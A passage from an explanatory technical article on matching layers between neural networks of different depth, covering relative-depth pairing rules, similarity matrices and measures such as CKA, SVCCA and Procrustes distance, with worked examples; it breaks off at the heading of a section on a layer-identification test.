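# How to match layers between neural networks of different depth

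## What it means for two layers to correspond

Layer matching is the problem of deciding which layer of one neural network corresponds to a given layer of another. The problem arises because researchers usually study a network's internals one layer at a time, and networks differ in how many layers they have. Suppose researchers train a small classifier on the internal activity at layer 20 of a 32-layer language model, and it predicts fairly well whether the model's answer is correct. They then want the same classifier for an 80-layer model. Layer 20 is only a quarter of the way through the larger model. Layer 50 is at the same relative depth as the original layer, but it may not hold the same information, or may hold it in a form the classifier can't use.

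*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that layer 21 of 32 is the best place to detect correct answers in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* that a tool like this detector is a function of one model's internal activity, so it does not apply directly to a successor or a competitor. New models come out constantly, and rebuilding every tool for each one takes a lot of work.

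### Layers, hidden states and directions

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Both parts take the tokens' current vectors as input and add their results back to those vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls a token's running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier blocks have added.

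Here, a layer is one full block, and its hidden state is the residual stream at the block's output. In residual image networks, a layer is one residual block. Because each block adds to the residual stream, neighbouring layers often hold much the same information, so a layer in one network may have several good matches in another.

Much of the work on network internals assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of hidden states, and that the further a hidden state lies along this direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Researchers call such directions features. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a feature. It computes the dot product w·h of a list of weights w and the hidden state h, then compares this score with a threshold. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the hidden state while the model runs to change its behaviour.

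The same direction can serve for both probing and steering, though often not equally well. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two uses in three models. The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment scored 0.96 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For truthfulness, however, steering along the probe direction shifted the models' answers only 21–64% as much as steering along the difference between the average "true" and "false" hidden states. Checking a layer match with a probe therefore doesn't establish that the match works for steering.

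A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that finds many features at once by rewriting a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the common version that *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) builds on, an encoder scores every dictionary entry, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then adds up the chosen directions, weighted by their scores, and training makes the sum resemble the original hidden state. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) used a two-model relative of the SAE with 131,072 entries, of which about 200 were active on a given token. A person or another model then has to describe what each entry responds to, and a new model normally needs a new dictionary and new descriptions.

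### Three senses of "correspond"

Two layers can correspond in their geometry, meaning that inputs close together in one are close together in the other. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) ran 2,048 web texts through Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, then found the ten nearest neighbours of one text, a notice about ice-climbing training. Layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma shared seven of the ten, and layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six. Layers 10 and 30 within Llama shared none. This kind of comparison uses only the distances inside each network, so it needs no map between them.

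The second sense is predictability, where a simple map computes one layer's hidden state from the other's. The map is usually linear with a constant added, h_target ≈ M·h_source + b, and the usual score is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (squared variation of the target around its mean).

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the map does no better than always guessing the average. The score can differ by direction, so one layer may predict another well while the reverse map does badly, for instance because the first layer contains all the information in the second and more.

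Two layers correspond in function if one can replace the other. To test this, researchers feed the hidden states of network A into the later layers of network B, usually through a small trained connector, and measure whether the joined network still does its task. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) frames the question in almost those terms. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) is stricter and requires connectors that perform well in both directions.

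A toy example separates geometry from the other two. Take two layers with only two numbers in each hidden state, the first tracking tense and the second tracking language:

| Text | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| She walks | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| She walked | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Elle marche | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

In layer A, the nearest neighbour of "She walks" is "She walked", at distance 1. In layer B, it is "Elle marche", at distance 2, because "She walked" is now at distance 10. But layer B is layer A with the first number multiplied by ten, so each can be predicted perfectly from the other. A tense probe for A works equally well on B if its first weight is divided by ten, and a connector that multiplies A's first number by ten would let the layers after B run exactly as before. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that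 invertible linear maps generally preserve neither distances nor angles.

High predictability can also hide a loss of function. Suppose two coordinates of the target have variances 99 and 1, and a map predicts the first exactly but always outputs the mean for the second. Its R² is 1 − 1/100, or 0.99. But its output carries no information about the second coordinate, which the target's later layers or a probe someone hopes to transfer may depend on.

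Two layers can match in function without sharing any information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one image network on plain patches of colour and another on greyscale handwritten digits. They then used a connector to join the early layers of the colour network to the late layers of the digit network, and trained it to sort colour patches into ten classes. They report 100% accuracy for the joined network, against 99.0% for the digit network on its own digits, although the colour data contained no digits. A connector can do this by sending each colour to a region that the digit network already assigns to one of its ten classes.

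Matching layers by function also does not always identify a single layer. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that a late layer of one small image network could feed a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy.

In language models, too, layers can correspond in one sense but not another. Wolfram and Schein conclude that models largely share the whole progression of neighbour structures from early layers to late ones. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested whether linear maps make independently trained models compatible, and found that the maps fail almost entirely at early and middle layers and work only at the last one or two. These results do not necessarily conflict, because two layers can share neighbour structure even if a linear map between them does not produce hidden states the other model can use. Klabunde and colleagues warn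 that scores for hidden states and scores for outputs may not rise and fall together. The one firm inference they allow is that if two networks behave differently, their hidden states must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step explains the whole difference.

Which sense of correspondence matters depends on what is being transferred. A probe needs the target layer to encode one property in a recoverable form. A steering vector also needs the later layers to respond to it as intended. An SAE needs the layers to match well across most of the hidden state, since its dictionary has to reconstruct all of it.

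### Why hidden states do not line up number by number

Hidden states from two models often can't be compared number by number, the first with the first and the second with the second, because they have different lengths. In one of Jiralerspong and Bricken's pairs, GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 numbers per token and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B has 4,096.

Even if the hidden states of two models had the same length, they could not be compared number by number, because the axes are arbitrary up to rotation. Let Q be a rotation matrix, so that QᵀQ = I, and suppose we replace every hidden state h with Qh. Each block takes its input from the residual stream through a matrix W and adds its result back through another matrix V. If we replace W with WQᵀ, the block receives WQᵀQh = Wh, as before. If we also replace V with QV, the block's result is rotated to match the new hidden states. The model then produces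 the same output for every input, although nearly every number in its hidden states has changed.

Models rescale the hidden state between blocks, which could in principle break the argument. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, relies on this. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so it treats one direction differently from the others, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to convert a LayerNorm model into an equivalent one that uses RMSNorm.

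Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried the rotation on a trained model. Its test loss changed by less than the difference between two training runs with different random starts. They also found that between 20 and 60 coordinates took extreme values in a typical layer of a model with 1,280 coordinates, which the argument does not predict. They mainly suspect Adam, the training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. The axes are thus arbitrary as far as the model's function goes, but training can still produce extreme values along some of them, and a few huge coordinates can dominate a distance between hidden states.

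Moving a finding between networks requires choosing a layer map and an activation map separately. The source network supplies hidden states, which are mapped into the target network's space. The layer map assigns one or more source layers to each target layer. The activation map turns a source hidden state into an estimate of the target's hidden state on the same input. A bad choice of either map can ruin the transfer, and you can't tell from a failed probe which one was at fault.

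### Choices to fix before comparing anything

Both networks must receive the same inputs, and the choice of inputs affects the result. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between models on neutral encyclopedia text and got R² values of 0.48 to 0.70 on new text of the same kind. On the question answers and restaurant-style reviews that carried their concepts, the same maps got 0.13 to 0.47. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that natural sentences align better than word lists or strings of invented words at every depth, with a wider gap in later layers. The comparison set should therefore include texts like those behind the finding, and it should be large, with some inputs held back for testing. A linear map from 4,096 numbers can fit 2,000 inputs almost perfectly for any pair of layers, so a high score on the fitting data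 is very weak evidence that two layers correspond.

The next choice is which token's hidden state to compare. For whole texts it is usually the last token's because, as Sudakov and colleagues explain, a token in these models receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so only the last has access to the full prompt. The main alternative is to average over all tokens, as *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging* (2026) does for two code models with different vocabularies. An average gives one stable vector per text but blurs anything that happens at a particular position. If a probe was fitted on last tokens, its layer match should be tested on last tokens too. The first token calls for caution because Jiralerspong and Bricken found hidden states up to ten times the median length in a Qwen model, especially at that position. They excluded any vector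 more than twice the median length from training.

Comparing layers token by token also requires a rule for pairing tokens. Models that share a tokenizer, such as the Qwen3 models in *VERS* (2026), produce hidden states that are already paired. Other models may split the same text differently, so that "1989" is one token in one model but "198" and "9" in another. Jiralerspong and Bricken take a window of tokens from each model, extend whichever window covers less text until both contain the same string, and then pair the last token of each. In a test on 1,000 texts, this procedure aligned about 99% for each of two model pairs, and most failures involved chat text with unusual characters. Gorbett and Jana instead match each token to the first token in the other model that ends at the same character or later. Their rule is simpler, but it can pair "198" with "1989", so that one hidden state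 reflects a digit the other model has not yet received. The window method looks safer for fine comparisons because the paired tokens always end at the same character.

The comparison also depends on where in the block one reads the hidden state. Wolfram and Schein read it at the end, after attention and feed-forward have both added their results. Reading it between attention and feed-forward, or taking only what the block adds, gives a different vector. For the last layer, one should also check whether the software has already applied the model's final normalization, since a normalized state is not comparable with the unnormalized states of the layers below.

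Finally, layers are not always numbered the same way, which makes it easy to be off by one. Wolfram and Schein number the block outputs from 1 and leave out the embedding. Sadeghi and Becker count from 0, so their layer 14 of 32 is the fifteenth block. Software that returns the embedding as entry 0 puts the twentieth block's output at entry 20, but in a list of blocks that starts from 0, entry 20 is the twenty-first block. The clearest convention is to call the embedding layer 0 and the first block's output layer 1. In the opening example, an error of one layer in the 32-layer model becomes an error of two and a half layers in the 80-layer model when scaled by depth.

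## Pairing layers by relative depth

The quickest way to choose a layer map is to pair layers that lie the same fraction of the way through their networks. This takes only the two layer counts, with no data and no training. Sudakov and colleagues write the rule as

source layer = ⌊target layer × source depth / target depth⌋

where depth is the number of layers and the half-brackets mean rounding down. They took it from *Command-V* (Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025), a method for moving trained behaviours from one language model to another. Wang and colleagues argue that what layers do tends to scale linearly with depth, so the second layer of a network should correspond to the fourth layer of one twice as deep.

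Two other rules take just as little computation. Same-index pairing matches layer 10 with layer 10, whatever the networks' depths. End-aligned pairing counts back from the output, matching the last layers, then the second-last, and so on. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, use end alignment to pass stored attention data between models. They call it simpler than proportional pairing and say it did slightly better in their experiments, though they give no figures. Sudakov and colleagues tested both and found that they performed almost equally on most measures.

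The right rule depends on what the extra layers do. Same-index pairing would be right if the deeper network repeated the shallower one's steps and then added new ones. End alignment would be right if the extra steps came first and both networks then finished with the same steps. Proportional pairing would be right if the deeper network spread the same computation over more layers.

### The three rules for 32 and 42 layers

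Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42. In the table, Llama is the target, Gemma is the source, and layers are numbered from 1.

| Llama layer | Gemma layer, same index | Gemma layer, proportional | Gemma layer, end-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| 16 | 16 | 21 | 26 |
| 20 | 20 | 26 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | 39 | 40 |
| 32 | 32 | 42 | 42 |

When a 32-layer network is matched to a 42-layer one, the proportional rule pairs layer 10 with layer 13 (10 × 42/32 = 13.125, rounded down). End alignment adds the difference in depth, 10, and so pairs layer 10 with layer 20. Proportional pairing is close to same-index pairing in the first layers and gradually shifts toward end alignment, which it matches at the last layer.

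If Gemma is the target instead, same-index pairing leaves out its layers 33 to 42, and end alignment leaves out layers 1 to 10. Proportional pairing covers nearly every layer but uses some Llama layers twice. Because it rounds down, mapping a layer to the other model and back may not return the same layer. Layer 10 of Llama maps to layer 13 of Gemma, but 13 × 32/42 = 9.9, which rounds down to layer 9. Rounding to the nearest whole number would give 10.

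The result also depends on whether layers are numbered from 0 or from 1. If numbering starts at 0, Llama's last layer is 31, and the rule gives 31 × 42/32 = 40.7. This rounds down to layer 40, the second-last layer of Gemma. Numbering from 1 pairs the two models' last layers, but it can match the first layer of a deeper target to 32/42 = 0.76, which rounds down to layer 0, the embedding.

Fu and colleagues describe a version that avoids both problems. It numbers layers from 0, divides each number by the network's depth minus one, and pairs the layers whose fractions are closest. This always pairs the two networks' first layers with each other, and likewise their last layers. It gives the same matches as the simple rule for the six layers in the table, but it matches Llama's layer 3 to Gemma's layer 4 instead of Gemma's layer 3.

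Papers also count layers differently. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) count the embedding as a layer, so they list 29 layers for Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Wang and colleagues list 28. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) chooses a fraction d and takes layer ⌊dL⌋ from each network of L layers. For image networks, it counts the batch normalization layers, which rescale activity, or the ReLU units if a network has no batch normalization. The same fraction may therefore select a different place in a network than it would if residual blocks were counted.

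### Nearest neighbours in 24 language models

The broadest evidence on these rules comes from Wolfram and Schein. They score each pair of layers with mutual k-nearest neighbours. For each input, they list the k other inputs whose hidden states lie closest in layer A, make the same list for layer B, and count the inputs on both lists. Averaging over all N inputs gives

score(A, B) = (1 / kN) × Σₓ |neighbours of x in A ∩ neighbours of x in B|.

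A text that shares seven of its ten neighbours contributes 0.7. "Closest" means the smallest cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two hidden states.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) uses nearly the same measure under the name neighbourhood overlap. Rotating the hidden states doesn't change the score, but stretching them can lower it, as in the tense-and-language example.

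Wolfram and Schein applied the measure to 24 open-weight models from five developers. The models have 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers, and one, Falcon Mamba, is not a transformer. The researchers ran each model on 2,048 web texts, took the hidden states from the last token, and set k = 10. Random neighbour lists would give a score of about 10/2,047, or 0.005. The real scores were far higher, so their size matters less than where the high scores fall in the similarity matrix.

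For every pair of models, the high scores ran along a diagonal, from early layers in both models to late layers in both. Wolfram and Schein also report that the best match for each layer was fairly close to the same relative depth in every pair. Middle layers matched as well as early and late layers did. Changing k raised or lowered the scores but left the diagonal in place, even at k = 1.

### What the diagonal test can distinguish

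To test the diagonal, Wolfram and Schein compared the average score inside a band of the matrix with the average outside it. If the deeper model has n layers and the shallower one m, the band contains every pair of layers i and j with

j ≤ i ≤ j + (n − m),

where i belongs to the deeper model.

Neighbouring cells of the matrix tend to have similar scores, so an ordinary t-test, which treats cells as independent, would overstate the evidence. Wolfram and Schein therefore used a block bootstrap, drawing overlapping 5 × 5 blocks at random from each matrix and assembling them into 100,000 scrambled versions of it. These keep the local similarity but lose the overall layout. The p-value is the share of scrambled versions in which the band stands out at least as much as in the real matrix. The largest p-value for any pair of models was 0.00484 with 5 × 5 blocks and 0.0154 with 10 × 10 blocks.

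This is strong evidence for a shared order of layers, but it doesn't support proportional pairing over same-index pairing or end alignment, because all three rules lie inside the band. Same-index pairing is one edge, i = j, and end alignment is the other, i = j + (n − m). The proportional line runs between them.

The width of the band also varies greatly. With 42 and 32 layers, it includes 11 Gemma layers for each Llama layer and covers 26% of the matrix. With 80 and 16 layers, it covers 81%, so the test shows only that scores are lower in two corners, where the start of one model is compared with later parts of the other. The three rules are identical for the 26 of 276 possible pairs that have equal depths. A sharper test would compare average scores along the three lines in pairs with very different depths.

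In Wolfram and Schein's ice-climbing example, layer 10 of Llama matches layer 20 of Gemma, and layer 30 matches layer 40. Both pairs are exactly end-aligned. Proportional matching would give Gemma layers 13 and 39 instead, which are off by seven layers and one layer. Layer 10 is 31% of the way through Llama, while layer 20 is 48% of the way through Gemma. The example concerns the neighbours of one text, so it can't show which rule works best on average, but it does show that two layers can share seven of ten neighbours without being at the same relative depth.

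### Where the correspondence bends

The study's clearest departure from proportional matching is between Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, which has 32. Their early layers match almost one to one, but the larger model's middle layers correspond to far fewer layers in the smaller model. The late layers resemble one another so much that the diagonal blurs. Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of any size need roughly 15 to 20 layers to parse their input, while a small model can do the more abstract work of the middle layers in fewer layers.

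Layer 10 of Mistral pairs with layer 10 of Llama under same-index pairing, layer 25 under proportional pairing and layer 58 under end alignment. If early layers match one to one, the proportional choice is 15 layers too deep. A gap that large is hard to reconcile with the claim that the best matches stay close to proportional depth in every pair of models. Layer 15 is almost halfway through Mistral but less than a fifth of the way through the larger Llama. For two models this different in depth, the similarity matrix is a better guide than either general description.

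*Semantic Convergence* (2025) found a similar bend when it compared SAE features from Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and Gemma-2-9B (42 layers). The table compares some of its highest-scoring pairs with the rules' predictions.

| Gemma-2-2B layer | High-scoring layer in Gemma-2-9B | Proportional | End-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 22 |
| 14 | 19 | 22 | 30 |
| 22 | 39 | 35 | 38 |

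The early pairs follow the same-index rule exactly, the middle pair falls between same-index and proportional pairing, and the last pair is one layer away from end alignment. In the Llama and Gemma example, the departure from proportional pairing went the other way. An early layer agreed with one deeper than proportion would predict, so no single correction to the proportional rule would fit both cases.

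Other work supports pairing layers by relative depth less directly, by showing that the same changes happen at similar relative depths in models of different sizes. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) measured how much the active SAE features overlap between related sentences, such as versions of a sentence in different scripts or wordings. The curves of overlap against relative depth had much the same shape in Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, but were noisier in the smallest.

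*A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the layers where probes best predict a problem's difficulty have different indices in models of different depth, which is evidence against pairing layers by index. But each model had two such places, a late one for probes used within one language and an earlier one for probes transferred between languages. The best layer can therefore depend on the probe's use, which a rule based only on layer counts cannot take into account. Finding that probe performance peaks at the same relative depth in two models also does not show that their hidden states match there.

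### Inputs that weaken the pattern

The diagonal also depends on the texts. When Wolfram and Schein gave one model passages from English books and another the German translations, agreement fell and only a weak diagonal remained, with the middle layers agreeing most.

They also compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. On web text, matching layers agreed strongly throughout. On prompts from IFEval, a test of instruction following, the late layers agreed much less. Both models have 42 layers, so the three rules give identical pairs and switching between them can't help. If a probe for instruction following fails to transfer between two such models, the cause may be a real change in the late layers rather than a wrong layer map.

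For random strings, the two models often had the same neighbours, but this similarity wasn't limited to layers at similar relative depths. Early and late layers all resembled one another because they grouped strings by their last few characters, while middle layers differed between models. A high score between layers at equal relative depth therefore means little if pairs at very different depths score just as high. Scoring a few mismatched pairs, such as an early layer with a late one, shows whether this is happening.

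Gabriel and colleagues found weaker agreement in the middle of the network even on ordinary prose. They ran small sets of short texts through four transformers and one Mamba model, and averaged the hidden states over all tokens. At each of five relative depths, they ranked the distances between texts in each model and measured how well the models' rankings agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.90 to 0.93 at the embedding, which they attribute to shared words. It fell to between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle of the network and rose to about 0.65 at the last layer.

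The results may differ partly because Wolfram and Schein, who found good counterparts at every depth, looked for the best match anywhere in the other model, whereas Gabriel and colleagues fixed the pairs in advance. Some of the drop could therefore come from poor pairing in the middle layers, where the rules can disagree, and some from real differences between the models. The comparison doesn't settle how much each contributes, because the two studies also used different measures and ways of combining tokens.

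### A linear map for every pair of layers

Neighbour lists test whether two layers share geometry. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether one predicts the other. They took two models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, and trained a separate linear map f from every layer of the smaller to every layer of the larger. They scored each map by its relative error,

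error = ‖h_large − f(h_small)‖ / ‖h_large‖,

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. Csordás and colleagues wanted two models with the same tokenizer whose developers had trained them independently, since a model that learned by imitating another might match it for that reason alone.

Some stretches of the larger model were easier to predict than others, but throughout the model the error was lowest near equal relative depth. Csordás and colleagues infer from this that the larger model is probably a "stretched out" version of the smaller. They reason that if it used its extra layers for entirely new computations, those layers should be hard to predict from the smaller model, and the number of predictable layers should be close to the smaller model's depth.

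The finding supports proportional pairing more directly than the band test does, but it comes from one pair of models in one family. Predictability is also weaker evidence about computation than it seems. A diagonal shows which small-model layer best predicts each large-model layer, but even the best map may miss part of the hidden state, and that part could contain new computations.

Such gaps are easy to overlook because the error formula divides by the full length of the hidden state rather than by its variation around the mean. If the mean accounts for 99% of the average squared length, a map that always outputs the mean has an error of about √0.01, or 0.1, even though it predicts none of the differences between inputs. The few extreme coordinates common in language models could have a similar effect if their values stay nearly constant.

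Csordás and colleagues have other evidence for their interpretation. In Llama 3.1 70B, the layers in the second half, except the last few, change the residual stream much less than those in the first half. Skipping one of these layers has little effect on how the model processes later tokens. They also found no signs that harder mathematics problems, or questions with more reasoning steps, shift computation to later layers.

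*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that larger models make effective use of about the same share of their layers as smaller ones. Neither harder tasks nor training models to reason at length raised this share. A constant share would help explain proportional pairing, because models of different depths would then finish their main computation at about the same relative depth.

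*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* tested models on puzzles about family relationships and found some evidence that the number of layers they use varies with difficulty. Some larger models reached plausible answers in fewer layers on easier puzzles, and models generally took more layers to combine information across tokens as the chain of relationships grew. The evidence was limited for pretrained models and clearer for models fine-tuned on the task. If processing depth varies with the input, any fixed pairing of layers will be right only on average.

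### Why proportional pairing might hold

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) studies how a language model's loss, its average prediction error, falls as depth increases. The paper doesn't match layers between models, but the three accounts of depth it compares have different consequences for layer pairing.

| Account | What extra layers do | Pairing it would favour | Loss for ℓ layers |
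|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional assembly | Build new, more abstract features on top | Same index | Depends on the data |
| Procedural assembly | Take smaller steps along a smooth path | Proportional | About 1/ℓ³ |
| Ensemble averaging | Add more noisy estimates of the same overall change | Proportional, but only loosely | About 1/ℓ |

The two formulas for loss follow from how errors accumulate. In ensemble averaging, each layer contributes an error of about 1/ℓ. If the errors are independent, ℓ of them add up to about 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, which gives 1/ℓ. When layers approximate a smooth path with ℓ straight steps, each step has an error of about 1/ℓ². If these errors are also independent, they add up to about √ℓ/ℓ², and squaring gives 1/ℓ³.

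Liu and colleagues separated the effect of depth from those of width and training data in about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, a set of language models of many sizes. The part of the loss that depends on depth ℓ fell as 1/ℓ^(1.2 ± 0.3), close to the prediction for averaging. The exponent alone doesn't settle whether the models are averaging, because in small test networks that learned a smooth path, it was also near 1 early in training and reached 3 only later.

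For their second line of evidence, they measured the angle between the hidden states before and after every layer in the Pythia family of language models. In the middle layers the angles were small, and they shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the model's depth. Both the smooth-path and averaging accounts predict this. But successive layers changed the hidden state in nearly unrelated directions, whereas on a smooth path each change should resemble the last. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers probably work by averaging, though they can't rule out other mechanisms.

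On the averaging account, a hidden state halfway through either network has received about half of the total change, so hidden states at equal relative depth should be similar. But no individual layer would have a unique counterpart. The low errors that Csordás and colleagues found near equal relative depth fit this account and a smooth path equally well. Their "stretched out" description may therefore be right about where the hidden states match, but the low errors don't show that the larger model performs the same steps in the same order.

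Liu and colleagues also allow that the middle layers may form a fixed number of groups with different functions, with more layers in each group in deeper networks. This seems to fit better with Wolfram and Schein's example, in which a text's nearest neighbours changed completely between layers 10 and 30 of one model. Proportional pairing would then match a layer to the right group but not to a particular layer within it.

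Other work also suggests matching a layer with a group of layers. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) found that one layer of a shallow network often corresponds to several neighbouring layers of a deeper one. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds for comparing a layer with a window of layers in the other network.

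The first and last layers differ from the rest. In the Pythia models, they rotated the hidden state by nearly 90 degrees regardless of the model's depth, which suggests that deeper models don't spread these layers' jobs over more layers. That would favour matching layers by index at the very start and by distance from the final layer at the very end, much as in the Gemma comparison. Off-by-one errors also matter most at the two ends, since a single layer there can change the hidden state so much.

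Proportional pairing is a reasonable first guess for the middle of the network, with a few layers on either side as further candidates. The range to search grows with the difference in depth. For models with 32 and 42 layers, same-index and end-aligned pairing differ by only ten layers. For the correctness probe at layer 20 of a 32-layer model, the candidates in an 80-layer model are layer 20 by index, 50 by proportion and 68 by counting back from the end, so choosing between them requires measurements.

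Pairing layers by the lowest raw error of a linear map is unreliable. Wang and colleagues tried this between Llama models with 28 and 32 layers and found the lowest error overwhelmingly at the earliest layers available, because later hidden states are harder to reconstruct. The resulting pairs also did poorly when used to transfer behaviours.

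## Comparing every layer with every other

Relative depth narrows the search for a matching layer but can leave several candidates that are far apart. A similarity matrix has a score for every pair of layers, with a row for each layer of one network and a column for each layer of the other. For networks with 32 and 42 layers, that makes 1,344 scores.

Building the matrix takes four steps:

1. Run the same inputs through both networks and save the hidden states at every layer.
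2. For each layer, stack the hidden states as rows of a matrix, in the same order for every layer of both networks.
3. Centre each matrix by subtracting the average of every column.
4. Score every pair of matrices, one from each network, with the same measure.

A row can represent a whole text or a single token. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) uses the last token of each input. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses every token except padding, the filler that makes texts equally long. If one network's rows are shifted by one position relative to the other's, every score is computed from mismatched inputs.

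### Three measures and what they ignore

Call the two centred matrices X and Y. Both have n rows, but they can have different numbers of columns. The most common measure is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The matrix YᵀX has one entry for each pair of coordinates, and the entry is large if the two rise and fall together across the inputs. The formula also has a geometric reading. For each layer, make an n × n table of the dot products between every two inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, so it runs from 0 to 1 and works for layers of any width.

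Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) starts by simplifying each layer. It finds the layer's principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most, and keeps enough of them to cover a fixed share of the variance, often 99%. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then looks for a weighted sum of coordinates in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It repeats the search for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average correlation,

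SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_c) / c,

where c is the smaller of the two numbers of components kept.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how far apart the layers remain after the best possible rotation Q:

distance² = min ‖Y − XQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗.

The last term uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Researchers usually divide X and Y by their own norms first, which puts the squared distance between 0 (identical up to rotation) and 2. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) lists Procrustes among the methods that need layers of equal width. Adding columns of zeros to the narrower layer meets this requirement without changing the formula's result.

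| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Ignores | Ignores | Responds |
| SVCCA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores, if it still keeps the same directions |
| Procrustes, normalized | Ignores | Ignores | Responds |

All three should ignore rotation, since a language model's axes are arbitrary up to rotation. It is less clear whether a measure should also ignore stretching, one kind of invertible linear change, as a small example shows.

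### A worked example

Layer A has two numbers per text, one for tense and one for language. Layer B has only one, for language. Each column of numbers already adds up to zero across the texts.

| Text | Layer A (X) | Layer B (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| She walks | (−1, −1) | −1 |
| She walked | (1, −1) | −1 |
| Elle marche | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Elle marchait | (1, 1) | 1 |

Multiplying B's column by A's tense column and adding up gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. With A's language column, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. So YᵀX = (0, 4), and its squared norm is 16. XᵀX has two 4s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √32, or 5.66. YᵀY is 4. The result is

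CKA = 16 / (5.66 × 4) = 0.71.

Multiplying A's tense number by ten doesn't change YᵀX, but the diagonal of XᵀX becomes 400 and 4, which gives a norm of about 400. CKA falls to 16 / (400 × 4) = 0.01.

| Measure | A and B | A with tense × 10, and B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | 1 | 0 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 is closest) | 0.59 | 1.80 |

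CCA gives a perfect score both times because A contains B's only number. It averages over the narrower layer, so the score doesn't reflect that B has lost tense and that a tense probe could not transfer from A to B. SVCCA drops from 1 to 0 because tense now makes up just over 99% of A's variance, so SVCCA's first step discards language. The CKA of 0.01 is misleadingly low, since the language number is the same in both layers and a language probe would still transfer perfectly.

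Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that a similarity measure should change when a layer's activations are stretched more in some directions than in others. They found that separately trained networks develop similar large principal components, so the relative amount of variation along each direction carries information about a layer. A measure that ignores this information, such as CCA, may also fail to tell layers apart, because it can score many pairs highly if each layer keeps most of what the previous one held.

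They also proved that a measure that ignores every invertible linear change gives the same score to all layers at least as wide as the number of inputs, provided the hidden states are linearly independent. CCA would then typically find a perfect match between any two layers, as would a linear map fitted to too few inputs. SVCCA avoids this only by discarding components, so its result depends on the cutoff. An easy way to avoid the problem is to use many tokens from each text, so that there are more inputs than the layer has dimensions.

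### The layer-identification test

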